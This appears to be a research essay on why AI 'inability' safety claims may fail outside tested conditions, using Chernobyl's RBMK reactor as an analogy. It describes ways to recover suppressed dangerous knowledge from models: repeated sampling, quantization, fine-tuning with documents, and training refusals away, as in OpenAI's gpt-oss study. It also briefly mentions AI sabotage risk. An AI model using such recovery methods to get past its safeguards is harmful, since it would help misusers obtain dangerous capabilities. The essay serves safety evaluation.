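Two methods partly succeeded. One corrupts the model's input and caused it to forget selectively, but methods of this type leave the weights unchanged, so they protect a system only while they are switched on. The other trained the model to refuse and withstood the attempts to extract the secret, but there was no evidence that the knowledge was gone. The best method varied between base models, so success on one model is weak evidence about the next.

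The software around a model can make a large difference to its measured ability, even when nobody has removed a capability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) provides an example. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It used two harnesses, the programs that pass the model the state of the game and carry out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

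| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the second, came out on the same day. The second harness was also cheaper at every setting, so extra spending does not explain the gap. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, but anyone who used its low-effort result to argue that the model could not solve such games would have underestimated the model by 80 percentage points.

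### More computing at run time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most unlearning tests always pick the most likely token, so the model gives the same answer every time. Deployed systems usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unlearned fact that is never the most likely answer can still appear occasionally, and a user who asks often enough will see it.

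Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this by generating many answers to each question and taking the most revealing one among k of them. Suppose the researchers generate n answers and c of them contain the secret. The chance that a random batch of k answers includes at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 200 answers leak, a single answer reveals the secret 1% of the time, but a batch of 64 does so about 54% of the time.

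On three benchmarks, models treated with nearly all existing unlearning methods leaked sharply more as the number of sampled answers rose. Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed a method that repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the material to be forgotten. On a benchmark of invented authors, a small Llama model treated this way leaked almost nothing in up to 128 answers. The results on news articles were more modest, with the method outperforming its rivals for most of the sample sizes tested.

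A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. One question was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model retrained without the news article also produced 669 in one of 64 answers, presumably because a nearby number is a natural guess. Leakage over many attempts is therefore evidence of suppressed knowledge only if it exceeds what a model that never saw the data would produce in the same number of attempts.

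A larger budget can also mean longer reasoning before a single answer. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, with the same weights and games. But it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, about twice its score at low effort, so more reasoning did not always raise the score.

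## Does the RBMK lesson apply to AI inability claims?

The RBMK lesson applies only partly to AI inability claims. The RBMK record shows that a safety property measured in some operating states does not always hold in others. Showing that a particular AI model will regain a capability requires evidence about AI models, which is strong for knowledge that developers have suppressed and weaker for knowledge the model never had.

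### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system has the safety property depends on its operating state.
2. Engineers have verified the property in only some operating states.
3. People will use the system in other states as well.
4. The verification therefore does not support the claim that the system has the property throughout its use.

The conclusion is only about the evidence, so a model may still be incapable in every state.

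The argument works only if "depends" means that the property could reverse within the permitted range. Almost every property varies a little with conditions, so if any variation were enough, no test would support a general claim. A known mechanism or a recorded reversal would be a reason to think the property could reverse. A developer can answer the argument by showing that the property's margin is larger than any change the untested states could cause.

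| Premise | RBMK record | What would support it for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The property depends on state | the void effect at Leningrad 1 went from −0.22β to +5.1β | the same model gains the capability when one condition of use changes |
| Verification covered only some states | engineers measured the coefficients above half power | the developer's record of the prompts, tools and training used in tests |
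| Use includes other states | no rule prohibited steady running below 700 MW | the terms on which people can obtain, modify and equip the model |

The reactor record supports all three premises only for the RBMK. Experiments in which unlearned models regained knowledge after quantization or retraining support the first premise for AI. The second holds for almost any test programme, since nobody tests every combination of conditions. The third premise, that use will go beyond the tested states, depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers controls the numerical precision and any further training, but has much less control over which documents users give the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can change all of these.

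The wording of an inability claim also affects how hard it is to verify. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold in any realistic setting, even after the developer publishes the model. A claim that the model is harmless however people modify or use it makes the permitted range as wide as possible, so testing cannot cover all of it. A developer could instead claim only that the model cannot do the harmful task as currently served. This is much easier to verify, but it is partly a control argument, because someone has to keep the model in that setting.

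### Chernobyl in writing about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They use Chernobyl partly to illustrate how people respond to danger. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, they cite Chernobyl and the Titanic as disasters that people struggled to believe in even after they had begun.

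The book also lists Chernobyl and leaded petrol among catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, replied that many predicted catastrophes never happened, including one that Yudkowsky had predicted would happen by 2010. He added that someone with a record of false alarms can still be right. His reply is a fair objection to a list of ignored disasters, because such a list leaves out the false alarms. It is a weaker objection to an argument about how a particular safety property can fail, because that argument doesn't depend on how often warnings come true.

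Other critics objected to the book's examples. Transformer's *Book Review* calls its five pages on reactors and the causes of Chernobyl "particularly misplaced", and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally of examples that "don't quite make sense".

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the RBMK argument in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement about the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942, with few of the safety measures people would now expect. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics, and point out that a large enough pile of uranium and graphite does not behave like the smaller piles tested before it. They worry that AI developers lack this kind of understanding.

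In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) write that Chernobyl taught engineers that adding external safety devices to an inherently unsafe reactor is not enough. They therefore want developers to build human values into a model from the start of training, so that its skills and values are hard to separate. One method they suggest is rewriting the training texts as the experiences of a single narrator.

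That lesson is too strong as nuclear history, since Canada has licensed reactors with a positive void coefficient that depend on fast, independent shutdown systems. It also seems to favour filtering the training data, which keeps a capability out from the start, but a property built in from the start still needs to be checked in later states. The RBMK's feedback was also inherent, and it changed sign as the fuel burned.

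Work on regulation uses reactor accidents differently. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by misaligned AI to argue for liability rules. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Those on safety regulation take lessons from it about risk management, government oversight, liability and incident reporting.

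None of these works applies the RBMK's changing void coefficient to inability claims. The argument set out in premises is an inference from the reactor record and the experiments on models, and nobody appears to have defended or criticised it in print.

Hatz offers some support for this kind of reasoning. She finds that a nuclear precedent can be a useful warning even when the two technologies differ greatly, and that the differences themselves can be instructive. She also reports other researchers' warning that one historical case is a very small sample. A single case is enough to disprove a general assumption, but it doesn't show how often partial testing misleads people.

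### Can anyone list a model's operating states?

A reactor has a fairly short list of conditions that matter, and engineers can measure most of them, but nobody has a complete list for a language model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) similarly argues that reactor incidents follow a limited number of patterns, while frontier AI systems have many possible designs and ways of failing. One could object that "verified range" therefore has no clear meaning for a model.

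The difference is real, but it does not help the developer, because a developer who cannot list the conditions cannot say how much of the permitted range the tests covered. Even five conditions (precision, further training, documents, tools and computing budget) with only three settings each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing each condition separately would not be enough, because some protections fail only under a combination.

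The RBMK's list was also less tidy in practice than it looks, since the ORM left out where the rods were.

A rough list of the ways a model can get a fact may still be complete. The fact must already be in the model's weights, enter through further training or its inputs, or follow from other things the model knows. Each route covers a huge number of cases, but a developer can at least consider the routes one by one. Skills are harder to divide up this way, because a model may combine several harmless skills into a new one.

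### Interpolation and theory

Reactor coefficients change fairly smoothly, so an engineer with measurements at two burnups can estimate the value in between, but model behaviour can change abruptly. In the experiment on forgetting novels, a straight line through the unlearned model's scores at full precision and 8 bits would give about 12 at 4 bits, but the actual score was 75.6.

This also makes the developer's position harder, since a gap between two tests is more dangerous when behaviour can change abruptly. Smooth behaviour would not have been enough for the RBMK either, because interpolation works only between measured points, and the test on 26 April 1986 began at 200 MW, far below the lowest power at which engineers had measured the coefficients.

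Chicago Pile-1 is a good example of what can justify going beyond the measurements. In a pile with a multiplication factor k below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that contains on average

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in total. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so the activity always levels off. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. The factor k changes smoothly as the pile grows, but the behaviour changes completely at that point, and someone who had only watched small piles would not have expected it.

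Fermi did expect it, because he had a theory that justified claims about states nobody had tested. Yudkowsky and Soares relate that he announced beforehand which withdrawal of the control rod would make the activity climb without levelling off. With k at 1.0006, the activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down.

A theory can also be incomplete. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb thought that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert, but it reacted, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. AI researchers can explain some reversals, such as those caused by rounding in quantized models. They have no theory that predicts a model's abilities in untested states as well as Fermi's theory predicted the behavior of his pile.

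### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Someone who wants a dangerous capability from a model may search for the conditions that restore it, whereas nobody at Chernobyl was trying to find the reactor's worst state. If 1 in 10,000 sets of conditions restored the capability, 10,000 random tries would have about a 63% chance of finding one. A person who knows the research on unlearning would do better, because published experiments show which conditions to try first.

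The operators pushed the reactor towards its most dangerous state partly by trying to carry on with their work. According to the IAEA's advisers, they could not bring the power back up to the 700 MW planned for the test, because the reactor had earlier run at half power and then fallen to a very low level. They changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead. They also withdrew rods to keep the reactor running as xenon built up. Quantizing a model to save money or fine-tuning it for a company's documents could similarly restore a capability without anyone intending it.

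A model that has regained dangerous knowledge is safer than the reactor in one respect, because it harms nobody until a person, or the model acting as an agent, uses that knowledge. Once the reactor was in its unstable state, a disturbance or a scram was enough to destroy it. Accidental recovery of the knowledge therefore matters mainly if someone with bad intentions notices it. A deliberate attempt to recover it matters more, and the danger depends on how much the model adds to what that person could already do. Someone who has good data on a dangerous subject and the skill to train a model on it may gain little from the result.

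### Knowledge that was never there

Ordinary operation gave the RBMK a positive void coefficient because the reactor already contained everything needed for one. But lowering the precision of a model that never learned a subject cannot create the missing knowledge, as the comparison model in the quantization experiment showed.

This objection is largely right, and it limits the argument. The RBMK is a good analogy for suppressed knowledge. A modest change in the reactor could change which of two opposing effects was stronger, much as rounding can erase the small adjustment that hides knowledge in an unlearned model.

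If the knowledge is truly absent, the first premise holds only for conditions that supply it, such as a relevant document, a search tool or further training on the subject. A developer who has shown that the knowledge is absent can reasonably extend the claim to untested levels of precision, but not to a model with a search engine. The developer would also have to state how much further training the claim allows for.

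A much more capable model might also work out missing facts from related ones. The filtered text models in these experiments had at most a few billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to how well frontier models could do this.

### Evidence that nobody acted on

The RBMK's designers had measured strongly positive void effects in older cores years before the accident. In August 1986, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported speculation among analysts that the Soviet authorities had knowingly given up some safety to hold down costs. The later Soviet commission partly supported this, finding that the designers had accepted a strongly positive coefficient to achieve high burnup.

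The IAEA's advisers point to two other warnings, an accident at Leningrad 1 in 1975 and a fuel failure at Chernobyl 1 in 1982, which led to very limited changes at most. The operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. In 1983 engineers measured the positive scram effect, but the plants kept the same rods. On this view, Chernobyl was mainly a failure to act on evidence, and more testing would not have prevented it.

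That is true of much of the record, but not all of it. According to the advisers, one of the main causes was that the operators took the reactor into a state that no procedure specified and no independent safety body had investigated. Measurements at low power with few rods inserted could have given the staff a specific reason to stop the test, although the response in 1983 suggests that the designers might have ignored those measurements too.

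The two failures are also connected. People who believed that the conditions for the scram effect would never arise did not have to dispute the measurements. They assumed that the reactor would be operated only in safe states, but no device or rule ensured this.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with results that are already public. Researchers have shown that filtered models can use dangerous facts from a document and can relearn a missing subject with little training. A developer who knows this might still claim that a filtered model is harmless however people use it. That developer needs to narrow the claim or prevent the uses that make it false, rather than test the model again.

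## How can an inability be checked over the whole range of use?

To support an inability claim over the whole range of use, a developer can test the model in every state users might put it in, or enforce a restriction to the states it has tested. Full testing is expensive because each new condition multiplies the number of states. Restriction means giving up some uses and paying for monitoring, and it works only while the developer controls the weights.

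After the accident, the RBMK plants combined the two approaches. They stopped sustained operation below 700 MW and kept measuring the void coefficient in the remaining range.

### Enforcing a tested range

Enforcing a limit requires measuring the variable it applies to and using that measurement to trigger an alarm near the limit and an automatic stop at it. The old RBMK limit on the ORM had only a slow measurement, with no alarm or automatic stop.

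A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce limits on several conditions of use. It chooses the numerical precision, so it can serve only versions of the weights that it has tested. If it lets customers train the model further, it can repeat its tests on each new version before the customer gets access. It can also count the answers, tokens and tool calls that each account uses, and cut the account off at the highest number it has tested.

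Documents are harder to limit, because a user can paste in any text and no instrument measures how dangerous a text is. The nearest substitute is a classifier, a second model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs. In the online change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes safeguards it planned in 2024. One classifier would score an answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could intervene before the answer was complete. In a slower process, a small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. The fast classifier corresponds to the automatic stop and the slower process to the alarm. Both make mistakes, so this kind of limit is much less exact than a limit on power.

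A limit can also apply to the wrong variable. Suppose a developer tests up to 64 answers to each question and limits each account to that number. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, a user with one account has about a 6% chance of seeing it. With ten accounts, the user gets 640 answers and the chance rises to about 47%. The limit leaves out how many accounts a person has, much as the ORM left out where the rods were.

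The developer loses all these controls when it releases the weights, because it cannot measure or stop what people do with their own copies. A licence may forbid some uses, but no device enforces it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the "lack of meaningful post-release interventions".

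Theft of a model's weights removes the developer's restrictions on use, just as release does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that a developer whose model could replace scarce weapons experts should argue that even stolen or modified weights would not make catastrophic harm much more likely. An inability claim that depends on restricted use therefore also depends on the developer's computer security.

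For a released model, the permitted range is whatever people can feasibly do with the weights. Testing has to cover that range, or at least its most dangerous part.

### How many combinations need testing?

The five conditions listed earlier were numerical precision, further training, documents, tools and computing budget. The wording of the prompt is a sixth. If each condition has four levels, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. At an assumed $1,000 each, preparing and testing them all would cost about $4.1 million.

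Software testers have the same problem and usually check less than the whole range. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) explain in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, that most failures depend on only a few conditions. A router might fail only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. To find that fault, testers need a test that combines the protocol with heavy traffic, whatever the other settings are. A set of tests that includes every pair of settings will find every fault of this kind.

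Two conditions with four levels each have 4² = 16 pairs of settings. One test can include only one of these pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. Covering every combination of settings for four such conditions takes at least 4⁴ = 256 tests.

For six conditions, the true minimums are higher, because one set of tests has to cover every pair of conditions, or every group of four. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) list lower bounds of 19 tests for pairs and 257 for groups of four. The smallest set they found for groups of four had 340 tests. At $1,000 each, 19 tests would cost $19,000 and 340 would cost $340,000.

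A set of 19 pairwise tests might well have missed the state that Chernobyl's Unit 4 reached on 26 April 1986, which combined old fuel, few inserted rods, low power and cooling water close to boiling. If each of these conditions had four levels, that state would be one of 256 combinations. The 19 tests would include at most 19 of them, so a set chosen without regard to the physics would have had at most a 7% chance of including the right one. Tests covering every set of four settings would certainly have included it. The pairwise tests might still have given a warning, since some would have combined low power with few rods.

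Even the larger set would have depended on a good choice of levels. LogiGear Magazine, a trade magazine for software testers, points out that most parameters are continuous, so testers have to reduce them to a few values. If engineers had chosen four levels of power between half and full, no set of tests would have included 200 MW. A developer who tests four amounts of further training has the same problem if the largest is far below what an attacker could afford.

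Across the kinds of software Kuhn and colleagues studied, no failure needed a combination of more than four to six conditions. In a NASA application they cite, 67% of the failures needed only one condition. Tests of every pair of conditions would have found 93% of the failures, and tests of every set of three would have found 98%. They warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more, and consider it insufficient for critical systems.

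These figures come from conventional software, so they are only a rough guide to language models. But at least one pair of conditions clearly matters, since further training combined with a relevant document defeated every protection O'Brien and colleagues tested. Testing every pair of conditions therefore seems a reasonable minimum for an inability claim.

Developers who test one condition at a time do not reach that minimum. Starting from a normal state and changing each of the six conditions in turn to its three other levels takes 1 + (6 × 3) = 19 tests. For any two conditions, these tests include only 7 of the 16 pairs of settings. For any four, they include 13 of the 256 combinations, about 5%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a later report by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate such fractions for any existing set of tests. A safety case could state these fractions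 to show readers how much of the permitted range the developer had tested.

### What follows from a run of clean tests?

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt in each state isn't enough. Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

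(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 1%. A developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the states and tasks the developer sampled. Three hundred attempts with no tools provide no bound for the same model with a search engine. The attempts also have to be independent. If the developer asks one question 300 times, the bound applies to that question and not to the whole subject.

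Sampling states at random from the whole range can still miss states in which the model succeeds. Suppose a developer picks one of the 4,096 combinations at random for each of 300 attempts, and the model fails every time. The 1% bound then applies to the model's average success rate over all the combinations. The model could still succeed every time in about 40 of them, and an attacker needs to find only one.

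The developer could instead make 300 attempts in each of the 4,096 combinations, or more than 1.2 million in total. Even then, if the model's true success rate were 1% everywhere, about 200 combinations would show no successes by chance.

### Training the model towards the capability

An engineer who knows whether each condition raises or lowers a property can test the extreme state instead of sampling the whole range. Operators of pressurized-water reactors do this with the moderator coefficient. A developer can similarly train a model to be dangerous, give it useful tools and measure what it can do. If the model still fails at a dangerous task, it will probably fail in less favourable states too.

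This inference assumes that extra training, tools and computing never make a model less capable. The assumption is usually reasonable, but in ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored lower at low reasoning effort than with none. Bad training can also damage a model, so a poor score after training may reflect the training rather than a lack of potential.

OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues call it malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data, a strong system for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

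The researchers rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and could be done while preserving its general abilities. To increase its biological capabilities, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with access to a terminal and a browser. All the tests used the highest reasoning effort.

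The biology results show why testing only the public version of a model isn't enough. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score was almost no evidence about what it knew. After the training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The trained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall, it did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It scored about the same as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

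The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In exercises on a simulated network, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, that training on puzzles did not fix. They also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but neither gained more than four percentage points.

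Repeated attempts could have made more difference. From the measured scores, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. 367 attempts may therefore be inside the range of use for one harm and outside it for another.

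OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model, but it is weaker evidence about whether filtering had permanently removed dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. But halving a dataset still leaves a lot of ordinary biology, so we can learn little from the comparison about the specific documents that the hazard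 filter removed.

The researchers did not restore those documents, and they list this among the study's limitations. For a designed inability, the state with the missing material restored is the most important one to test. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing it when they retrained their filtered models on the missing subject, though their models were much smaller.

The study had other limits. Its specialist training sets were fairly small, and its puzzles included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The software around the model was simple, although earlier work had found that agents do better when they can delegate tasks to one another. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

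OpenAI also based part of its case for release on a comparison with other open models, some of which scored about as well as the released gpt-oss on most biology tests. This argument is about added risk, so it could succeed even for a dangerous model if similar models were already public. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a High level without any one of them making a clear difference.

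A worst-case test also becomes outdated as elicitation methods improve. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that hid models' abilities behind passwords, notes that researchers have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. By then, a developer cannot withdraw the weights.

### What rules and policies require in 2026

Evaluators call trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test elicitation. The main European text on it is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it accept that they should evaluate a model throughout its lifecycle and keep checking whether their safeguards work.

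Signing is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an online guide to the EU's AI Act, explains that a developer may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the guide gives August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcing them.

An appendix to the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches both what misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists this requirement alongside the 2025 practices of eight developers, which included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores over five attempts in some weapons tests.

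The British government's AI Security Institute describes its checklist for elicitation experiments in a post titled *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The institute explains that elicitation also helps it relate a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different attackers. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

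The table compares the methods named in the two texts with what OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Neither text offers its list as complete.

| Condition | EU Code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute | AI Security Institute post | Tests by Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | named | named | refusals trained away |
| Numerical precision | not named | not named | no variation reported |
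| Further training | named | not named | yes, without the filtered documents |
| Documents | not named | only through internet access | through web browsing |
| Tools and software | named | named, including teams of agents | browser and terminal, in simple software |
| Computing budget | named | several answers per question | high reasoning effort and repeated attempts |

The institute omits further training, which is understandable for a model that outsiders can use only through the developer's service but would be a serious gap for an open-weight model. Neither list includes numerical precision, an omission that matters mainly for models that have gone through unlearning. The Code's requirement to match expected use could cover precision and documents, but only if the developer thought of them.

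Anthropic's policy has no such list. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety, but does not prescribe the methods. For the risk of AI sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, such an argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". The policy therefore still allows inability arguments, but does not specify how widely a developer must test them.

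In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the evaluations were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities. It also admitted that it could not use its methods to confidently predict the safety margin its policy had called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

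Anthropic also extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six in 2024, to avoid rushed tests with poorer elicitation. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, it promised public risk reports every three to six months. In May 2026, it refined the rules for issuing updates between reports when an individual model's risks require them.

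Retesting at a fixed interval makes sure that developers apply new elicitation methods to old models. It is less suited to sudden changes in use. The launch of a new search tool or fine-tuning service can immediately take a model outside its tested range, so it should trigger new tests.

More frequent testing will not help much if the tests cannot separate capable models from incapable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But Anthropic had already warned, in the system cards published with that model and its predecessor, that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, so that its case would not depend on the capability assessment alone.
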